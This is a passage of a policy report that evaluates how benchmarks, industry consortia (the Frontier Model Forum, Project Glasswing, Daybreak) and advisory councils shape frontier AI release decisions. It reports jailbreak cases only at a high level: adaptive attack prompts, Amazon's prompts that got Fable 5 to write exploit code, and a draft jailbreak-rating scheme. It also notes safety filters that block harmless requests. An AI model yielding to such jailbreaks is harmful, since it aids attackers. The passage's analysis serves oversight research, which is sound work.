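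Another objection is that AILuminate tests only one answer to each prompt, while a determined user will keep trying. Cisco argues that single-turn benchmarks systematically understate the risk from repeated attempts. A preliminary study in MLCommons' own paper supports this. The company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons acknowledges that an expert attacker would get many more harmful answers than its grades suggest, and plans to test longer conversations. Until then, the jailbreak benchmark partly addresses this objection.

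The developers' role in writing the test is harder to assess. MLCommons says that none of the tested models has advance access to the official prompts or the jury. This makes cheating harder, but it does not stop developers from arguing for a lenient definition of harm when the working group writes the standard. There was also no public comment period. When MLCommons tests a model through the developer's own service, the secret prompts pass through that company's computers, which the paper's appendix lists as a way the benchmark could fail.

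The results show little sign of favouritism. Claude models from Anthropic, which has nobody on the board, got higher grades than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Google's small Gemma model also did well. MLCommons has also been fairly candid about its mistakes. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the people who built version 0.5 found problems that could have given users a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers worked to fix them for the next version.

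The most serious limitation for frontier models is that AILuminate tests little for catastrophic risks. Only one of its 12 categories covers weapons of mass destruction. If a chatbot gave dangerous answers to 60 of the 1,000 weapons prompts, its overall score would rise by only half a percentage point. The separate grade for each category would reveal the problem, but a buyer who looked only at the overall grade could miss it. The chatbot test also does not measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or sabotage its developer's work. Outside evaluators who test models before release are better placed to investigate these dangers.

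### The Coalition for Secure AI and the Agentic AI Foundation

Frontier developers also support two consortia that work on shared technology and do not grade models. The Coalition for Secure AI, part of the standards organisation OASIS, began in 2024 with sponsors including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It publishes guidance on protecting AI systems from attack, including ways to check that nobody has tampered with a model between developer and customer.

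The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The new foundation looks after common tools for agents, such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect models to outside data and software. Its *Governing Board* page lists a chair from Amazon Web Services and members from Google and OpenAI.

A developer might delay a product until it met one of these security recommendations or worked properly with the protocol. But a model could pass both checks and still be dangerous, because they concern tampering and compatibility rather than what the model might do when people use it.

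## The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of rival developers that work together on the most severe risks of their models, mainly that a model could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a major cyberattack. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, according to Anthropic's launch announcement of 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, listed the same six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). He came to the Forum from the Brookings Institution.

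The Forum offers its members confidentiality. Under a legal agreement, a company might warn five competitors about a flaw that it would not describe to a working group open to anyone. Unlike the Partnership on AI, the Forum has no members from outside the industry, and it doesn't grade models as MLCommons does.

### Members, board and money

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, like MLCommons, but has a policy against lobbying. Members' fees fund it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2024 figure is less than a quarter of the Partnership's revenue for 2024. If the six members split the 2025 figure equally, each would pay about $500,000. The annual report does not give the number of staff.

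Each company has one seat on the board. Four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Microsoft's director is its chief responsible AI officer. The directors can take a recommendation back to their employers, but most of them probably don't approve releases.

At the launch, the founders promised to bring in outsiders through an advisory board, which they said they would set up "over the coming months". OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) repeated the promise in October. The September 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page still described a future global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society, but that sentence was gone by September 2026. The Forum's *Publications* page, which lists its news and reports, has no announcement of the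 board's creation, so the companies seem to have dropped the idea.

Outsiders can contribute in smaller ways, but they have no vote on the board, which consists entirely of the companies' representatives. Biosafety experts from outside the companies attend working group meetings, and researchers can receive grants. The Frontier Model Forum also invited public comments on a framework for jailbreaks until 21 December 2026, although it will review them in consultation with its members.

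To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify without having the best model. The Forum's *Membership* also requires companies to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support outside evaluations and fund the Forum for at least three years.

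One membership condition requires a company to provide evidence of safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". This is the closest the Forum comes to a rule about releases, but a company can meet it with a process that has never stopped one. The published conditions include no later checks and no penalty for a member that weakens its process. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause, but it remained a member and probably still met the condition.

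### What members tell each other

The Forum began by drawing members' attention to material that one of them had already published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement that went further. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

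- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, attack computer systems or act autonomously

News of a dangerous capability is probably the information most relevant to a release decision, because a company that learns of one in a rival's model has good reason to check its own next model before launch.

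The agreement limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all restricted to safety and security. A company may use a competitor's warning to strengthen its safeguards, design evaluations, look for the same weakness in its own systems or revise its internal policies. It may also train a model on synthetic data to close a known safety gap. The brief mentions no duty to repair a flaw, repeat a test, delay a launch or tell the sender what happened next.

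Suppose one member discovers a prompt that defeats its biology filter and shares it. Another member, a week from launching a model, finds that the prompt works on that model too and adds a safeguard. The Forum would have influenced the release at level 1, or at level 2 if the safeguard delayed the launch. But the second company could also decide that the risk was tolerable and launch on time, apparently without breaking the agreement. The public would probably not hear about either decision.

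In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on how models should respond to "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A company that adopted this guidance might change its safeguards by having its chatbot refuse different questions.

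By May the Frontier Model Forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not name a firm, a model or an improvement. In June, Meserole presented the agreement to Congress as one of the Forum's main achievements, but also gave no example of anything a member had changed.

The claim is believable, because the same trick can work on several companies' models and a warning takes little effort to test. But it comes from an organisation the companies fund and govern, and outsiders can't check it. Felstead (2025) observed in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that there were very few public details about how the sharing worked. The Forum has since explained the permitted uses, but it has not described a single case from beginning to end.

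Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported one specific use of the channel. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, it said the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one in breach of its owner's terms. The companies have an obvious commercial interest in preventing this. Meserole also argued to Congress that it matters for safety, because the copy acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards. If a company blocked suspicious accounts after a tip from a competitor, it would be restricting access to a product already on sale, not reconsidering whether to release it.

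The agreement covers only information sharing. It does not commit members to jointly delaying a dangerous model, perhaps partly because they fear antitrust law. Felstead thinks the Forum is suited to high-level principles and some exchange of information. He thinks direct agreements between companies could go further, for example by having them test each other's models or pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold.

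### The report on third-party assessment

The Forum has published five technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice. The one most relevant to outside influence on releases appeared in August 2025 and covers third-party assessments, in which people outside a company examine its models or safety claims.

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by purpose. In "confirmation", outsiders check the developer's own work. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research, an assessor might rerun the tests. Assessors can also review whether a test measures the right thing, or examine the whole argument from the test results to the decision to deploy. In "robustness" assessments, outsiders choose their own methods, as the evaluators METR and Apollo Research do, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would.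 In "supplementation", specialists build tests that the company lacks the expertise or staff to build.

The report usefully explains how testing can go wrong. A test of pathogen knowledge may measure general microbiology rather than whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A hacking exercise may test puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack a real system. The report also advises reviewers to watch for developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

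But the report places few demands on the developer. The Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work, and lets the company decide the timing and depth. The Forum also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. The report contains no procedure for cases where the assessor thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees, and it leaves arrangements for funding assessors and sharing their findings to future work.

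The Forum says that where the report refers to developers' practices, it "primarily describes approaches used or considered by various FMF members" and does not prescribe standards.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that all six current members of the Forum endorsed outside testing in July 2023, when they signed a set of commitments that began with having both insiders and outsiders red-team their models. By June 2025, companies also had to support third-party evaluations to join the Forum.

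Two members' later frameworks show little sign of the report's influence. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework involves outside experts "as needed", which is no firmer than the Forum's "where appropriate". Anthropic's July 2026 policy is much more specific, but its rules on who may review the company and what reviewers may publish can't have come from the Forum's report, which contains none of them.

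A thorough comparison would cover all six members' frameworks immediately before and after August 2025. A company that borrowed the Forum's division of the subject into "confirmation, robustness and supplementation" would be easy to spot, because the division is unusual. But a borrowed heading would matter for releases only if the company tested something differently as a result.

### The AI Safety Fund

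The Forum also supports outside research through the AI Safety Fund. The Fund began in October 2023 with commitments of more than $10 million and has since grown to $12 million. The money came from the Forum's four founding companies and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn.

The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, administered the Fund at first. An advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience was to support its work. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the Fund's administration. This put the companies' own association in charge of grants for research into their products. The Forum's annual report does not mention the advisory committee.

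The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients and added cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum highlights two projects:

- The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving practical problems in laboratory work on viruses. Many of these problems depend on details that a scientist would see at the bench, so the test includes original photographs and microscope images.
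- Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, arranged by the steps an attacker would have to take. In December 2025 it had not yet released them, pending a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

The virology test is probably the Fund project most likely to have influenced a release. A high score would give a developer a reason to add biology safeguards before launch. The Frontier Model Forum says the questions are available to companies' safety teams, but it does not name a developer that has used them or a decision that a score affected. System cards are the obvious place to look for evidence of use, since developers often describe their biology tests there. If a developer added the test to its evaluations, the Fund would deserve a 1, unless SecureBio would have built the test without the Fund's money.

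### How members scored on the White House commitments

Forum members did better than other companies in a study by Wang and colleagues, as they should if the Forum improves its members' behaviour. The study covers 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The eight commitments covered subjects such as red teaming, information-sharing and the protection of model weights. The researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met. They searched by hand and with a language model, and counted only information that was public by the end of 2024.

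The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%. The Forum's six members took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%.

Four of the indicators cover information-sharing: whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares with governments, whether it has a forum or mechanism for doing so, and whether that mechanism covers risks. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum might earn a company at least one of these points, in which case part of the members' lead would only reflect their membership. The scores also can't show whether the Forum's own sharing agreement worked, because the companies signed it three months after the cut-off.

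Other factors may explain part of the difference. The Forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines, and the study gives higher scores for publication. Early signatories also tended to score higher, and all six members had signed in the first group. Some members may also be richer and have larger policy departments.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, although the Forum had published a brief on basic security practices in July 2024. The result is less damning than it looks, because companies may keep security measures secret for good reasons and Meta was then giving away the weights of its main models.

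Amazon and Meta would make a better test, since they joined the Forum almost a year after they signed the commitments. If their scores had risen faster after May 2024 than those of similar companies outside the Forum, membership would be a plausible cause. The study has only one set of scores, so it can't show whether this happened. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed their behavior. Similar reports from the Forum's members would help show whether membership changed their behavior.

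### Whether the Forum spreads good practice

The Frontier Model Forum claims "a key role in pioneering" safety frameworks, but it may mostly write down what its members already do. Anthropic's history supports this view, since the company was already reviewing its compliance with its own framework when the Forum published its first brief on the components of such frameworks in November 2024. The Forum also describes its May 2025 brief on biological risk as highlighting an "emerging industry consensus", which suggests that the companies had begun to agree before the brief was written.

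Still, documenting safety practices can help spread them, because the six companies don't all follow the same ones. A safety manager at a less careful company can show an executive that competitors let outsiders attack their safeguards before launch, and ask why their own company doesn't. Amazon and Meta also had to meet the Forum's conditions to join, which could have pushed them to publish guidelines or strengthen their reviews, although the White House had already asked them for commitments and a government summit in Seoul produced more commitments in the year they joined.

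The Forum could also influence deployment decisions through governments. It has commented on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and says it contributes to developing standards. But a text that six competitors can all accept is likely to be undemanding. A regulator that had copied the Forum's report on third-party assessment would have had weaker rules than those Anthropic later set for itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to create a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

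The objection is much weaker against the information-sharing agreement. If only one company knows about a jailbreak, the other five cannot already be defending against it, so they learn something new from a warning. The agreement is therefore the Forum activity most likely to have changed a safeguard, and also the one the public knows least about.

The Forum scores 0 on the scale of influence. Its annual report, its publications on information-sharing and its director's testimony do not link it to a change in any particular release. The claim of concrete improvements might justify a 1 if a member company confirmed it. One sentence in a system card would be enough. The company could state that it had repaired a safeguard before launch after another member warned it, without revealing how the attack worked.

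## Project Glasswing, a consortium formed around a restricted release

Project Glasswing gives its members access to a restricted model, whereas the Frontier Model Forum lets its members warn each other about a dangerous model but not use it. Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026 together with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Organisations that maintain widely used software would use the model to repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public.

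### What partners received and what they owed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The partners were also prospective customers, because after the preview period participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

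Consortium members committed only to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic made a firmer commitment to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on any repairs it could disclose. Neither commitment concerned whether the model was safe to release.

Anthropic announced no board, charter or voting rights for the Project Glasswing partners, and it decides who joins. The members it added in June each had to meet its security requirements before getting access to the model.

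### Which came first

Anthropic said it formed Project Glasswing because of capabilities it had observed in the model, and that a general release of such models would need better safeguards. On this account, the consortium was a way to carry out Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold the model, even though the two were announced together.

The account is open to some doubt, because many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. Their early results could have helped persuade Anthropic to keep the model restricted, though Anthropic has not said so. A launch plan written before the partners got access would help settle the question.

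The partners also made a restricted release possible by agreeing to take part. If none had joined, Anthropic would have had to keep the model to itself or find another way to release it. But every limited release needs willing users, so counting their participation as influence would mean that any early customer influences the terms of sale.

### Partners' findings and the list of users

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had separately reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

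Anthropic could learn from these findings how capable the model was, but little about whether its safeguards would withstand misuse by the public. The findings were a reason for continued caution, and Anthropic kept the model restricted in May, but the reason it gave was that no company had developed strong enough safeguards. It did not say that partners' results had changed a planned release date.

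Outsiders could check little because Anthropic published mostly totals, since details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it. Anthropic published its May update well within the promised 90 days, but then left its public ledger of disclosed flaws unchanged until about the start of September, according to Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck.

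In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the list of users, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributed the opposition to security concerns and a shortage of computing power. On 2 June Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has publicly explained why the expansion went ahead after the objection.

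Anthropic gives its partners some credit in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes several weeks of work with them, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The company writes that conversations with the software industry and governments "informed" how it expanded the programme.

This is the most direct claim that partners influenced access, but it comes from the host, Anthropic, which does not identify anyone the partners recommended or opposed. The new group did fill gaps in the first one, such as power, water and healthcare. Partners may have pointed these out, but Anthropic could also have spotted them from its own list.

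### The June releases and Amazon's report

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing partners the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to offering a public version.

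The work was presumably well advanced by 2 June. Anthropic later said it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. It also made the filters deliberately cautious. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says they would sometimes block harmless requests but would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Government bodies and private organisations tested the safeguards before launch, but Anthropic did not attribute the launch date or the filter settings to reports from Glasswing partners.

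One of those partners, Amazon, set off a much bigger change on 11 June, two days after the launch, when it told US officials that its researchers had found prompts that got round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It did not name them, so it is unclear whether any were Glasswing partners.

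Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. They then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

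The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said Dario Amodei had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw it and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

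They also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with less capable models, they identified the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who heads the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it.

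Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop also linked the models' return to an agreement with the Commerce Department on new safeguards.

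In this case, an outside finding clearly led to a change in deployment. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks and came back with a different safeguard. That is level 2 on the scale of influence, whether or not the finding deserved such a response.

Amazon and the government deserve the credit, however, not Glasswing. Amazon tested a publicly available model, and it already had a close relationship with Anthropic as an investor and a seller of its models. It took its findings to officials, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it needed the consortium to do so. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, though Nolan considered it unclear whether Amazon had acted at the government's request.

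The consortium's own contribution came afterwards. Anthropic began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

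Under this scheme, a jailbreak that revealed only what weaker models already provide would rate low on the first criterion. Anthropic proposed using the ratings to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks. Glasswing would score 1 if Anthropic showed that a rating had led it to repair a safeguard and that partners had shaped the criteria behind that rating. Until then Glasswing scores 0, even though one of its members caused a level 2 change.

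### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI also gives selected defenders special access through a programme called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded the programme on 10 August 2026, days after announcing a delay to its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. In Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's general models refuse fewer requests from approved users doing defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, as Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* explained.

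OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to Daybreak customers first, with a wider rollout to paying users to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Early access did not necessarily come with fewer safeguards, since an OpenAI help page lists Astra with standard safeguards and does not include it among the models with reduced refusals in the Blue tier. Glasswing partners, by contrast, received a version of Anthropic's model with fewer safeguards than the public one.

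OpenAI's staff choose which companies join Daybreak's partner programme, and OpenAI approved Astra through a separate internal process. The programme's website displays praise from partners such as Akamai, which wrote that it was encouraged by an earlier model's abilities. The praise is useful publicity for OpenAI, but it does not show that a partner's criticism changed Astra's safeguards or release date.

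Glasswing began as a named group of partners but has since become more like Daybreak, and is now largely a category of customer. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers that security teams can apply to join, and said Glasswing members would move into the Specialized Access tier. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) described the programme as a way for vetted professionals to test these models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's later model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available to security teams and life scientists through similar verification programmes.

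### Whether a consortium makes caution workable

A developer that completely withholds a model gives up revenue and leaves defenders without a useful tool, while its rivals may soon release something similar. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. A consortium makes waiting easier, because the developer can keep the model from the public while defenders use it to find flaws.

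Supporters praised Glasswing on roughly these grounds. Bloomberg Government's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called Anthropic's approach public-spirited. Mike Britton of the security company Abnormal AI also endorsed a controlled release to vetted organisations in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

The argument depends on what defenders can do with the time. Fable 5 came out 63 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, less than the 90 days software companies conventionally get to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Some partners had started weeks earlier, and Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to preserve their advantage after the release. But the low number of open-source fixes in May suggests that many defenders needed longer.

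Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that critical infrastructure providers find it particularly hard to repair flaws. She also questioned how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit.

Partners also have commercial reasons not to oppose Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models on their cloud platforms, so they can earn more when Anthropic widens access. A security company with early access may gain an advantage over competitors without it. Any partner that criticised a release might worry about being left out of the next one. Partners' silence is therefore weak evidence that they considered a release safe.

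Amazon's report shows that financial ties don't guarantee loyalty, because a major investor helped get Anthropic's newest model withdrawn. But Amazon is a huge company that also develops its own models, and a small software foundation would find it much harder to challenge Anthropic. Amazon also had to go outside the consortium to get the model withdrawn, since Glasswing gave its members no formal power to object.

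People outside the group had even less say. Ji asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should set the terms of such partnerships and choose whom to invite. All the launch partners were based in the United States. The June expansion brought in foreign members, reportedly including Samsung, the payments network Swift and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*. They joined as users of the model, with no vote on its release. When the export controls came ten days later, hospitals and researchers in Britain were among those who lost access to Fable 5, according to the British MP Al Carns.

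In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the ideal home for this kind of work. Such a body could have let excluded organisations apply to someone other than Anthropic, and let partners publish a joint opinion before a general release. The October changes instead left Anthropic in charge of admission.

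## Advisory councils at Google, Axon and OpenAI

An advisory council is a group of outside experts to whom a company describes its plans and asks for comment. Unlike Project Glasswing's partners, who use a product and sometimes comment on it, council members only comment. The company doesn't have to follow their advice, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release. If executives reject the advice, council members can accept the decision, resign or go public.

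### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google picked the members and planned four meetings for that year.

The council's membership was controversial from the start. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew after a few days. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had given any advice.

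The council scores 0 on the influence scale. It failed because too many people, particularly inside Google, refused to accept it as a legitimate source of advice. Google could reasonably argue that a council on contested questions needs members with a range of political views, but it had not agreed with anyone outside management on how to choose them, so it had little basis for defending its choices when the protest began. Google's current AGI Futures Council avoids this kind of dispute by having no outside members.

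### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included specialists in AI, law, civil liberties and policing. The board could publish reports and saw some products while Axon was still designing them, but Axon decided what to sell.

In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras. It found the technology too unreliable to justify this use ethically, and called for much higher accuracy and equal performance across races and genders before anyone reconsidered. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, accepted the advice and said the company would not sell face matching on its cameras for the time being, but would continue research.

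This is good evidence of influence, because the board published its reasons and the company agreed that it was following them. It is less certain that Axon would otherwise have sold the feature. It had no such product on the market, and cities were already starting to ban police use of face recognition, so it gave up fairly little by agreeing. The advice is rated 2, and later events confirm that the result was a delay. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun a trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition. Axon described the trial as early field research, not a product launch.

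The board's second major dispute concerned drones armed with Tasers. For about a year, it considered a small police trial in which officers would use the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified controls for a trial and began preparing a public report.

On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans to develop Taser drones that could be stationed in schools and other public places to stop mass shootings. Members of its AI ethics board had pleaded with the company not to make the announcement.

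Smith paused the project on 5 June. In announcing the pause, he expressed regret that members were leaving, so he already knew about the resignations. The next day, nine of the twelve members explained publicly why they were resigning.

The vote scores 0, since Axon later announced a larger version of the plan the board had rejected. The resignations and the publicity around them probably score 2. They weren't solely responsible for the outcome, because many people outside the board also condemned the idea of armed drones in schools. Smith also said he had meant the announcement to start a discussion, so Axon may have had no launch date to postpone.

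Axon called its decision on the drone a pause. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, which makes small drones for police and military units. It also created a new advisory group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The members who resigned had therefore delayed the drone but could no longer advise Axon on its next product.

### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025, while under pressure over ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users. By March 2026 it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that the chatbot had contributed to deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

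OpenAI chose the council's members itself. It had consulted many of them informally earlier in 2025, then looked for more people in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. The members include David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital, and Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who works on technology and mental health. Another member, the public health expert Robert Ross, had already advised a commission on OpenAI's non-profit work. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* criticised that omission, which was awkward given the lawsuits.

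According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), members advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. They first met as a council the week before the announcement, and OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings. The company also wrote, "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". The announcement does not mention whether members are paid, which unreleased plans they may see or whether they can publish their advice.

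The council began with eight members, but OpenAI's page now lists six and gives no reason for the change. The lower number is therefore not evidence that anyone left in protest.

OpenAI does describe one specific effect of the members' advice. When it developed parental controls for ChatGPT, it asked some of them which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It says their feedback shaped the tone of these messages. This change to a safeguard justifies a tentative 1, but OpenAI is the only source for it, and the consultation took place before the council formally existed.

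### The plan for an adult mode

The council faced its first big test within hours of the announcement, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* reported. He argued that the company had restricted the chatbot out of caution about mental health, making it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. OpenAI described the broader principle as treating adults like adults.

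The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, says Altman had not warned his employees before posting about the plan. It is therefore doubtful that the council had a proper chance to discuss it first.

OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. On 20 January it began introducing age prediction, which estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) presented this as a way to protect teenagers and give adults more freedom.

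OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode that month. According to the Journal's sources, the members unanimously objected, warning that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to get access. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense attachments to the chatbot.

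The Decoder writes that the members "voted" against the plan, but other summaries of the Journal's report describe only a unanimous warning, so it is unclear whether the council held a formal vote like Axon's. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) quotes the description "unanimous—and furious". OpenAI had told members that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that work on the feature continued.

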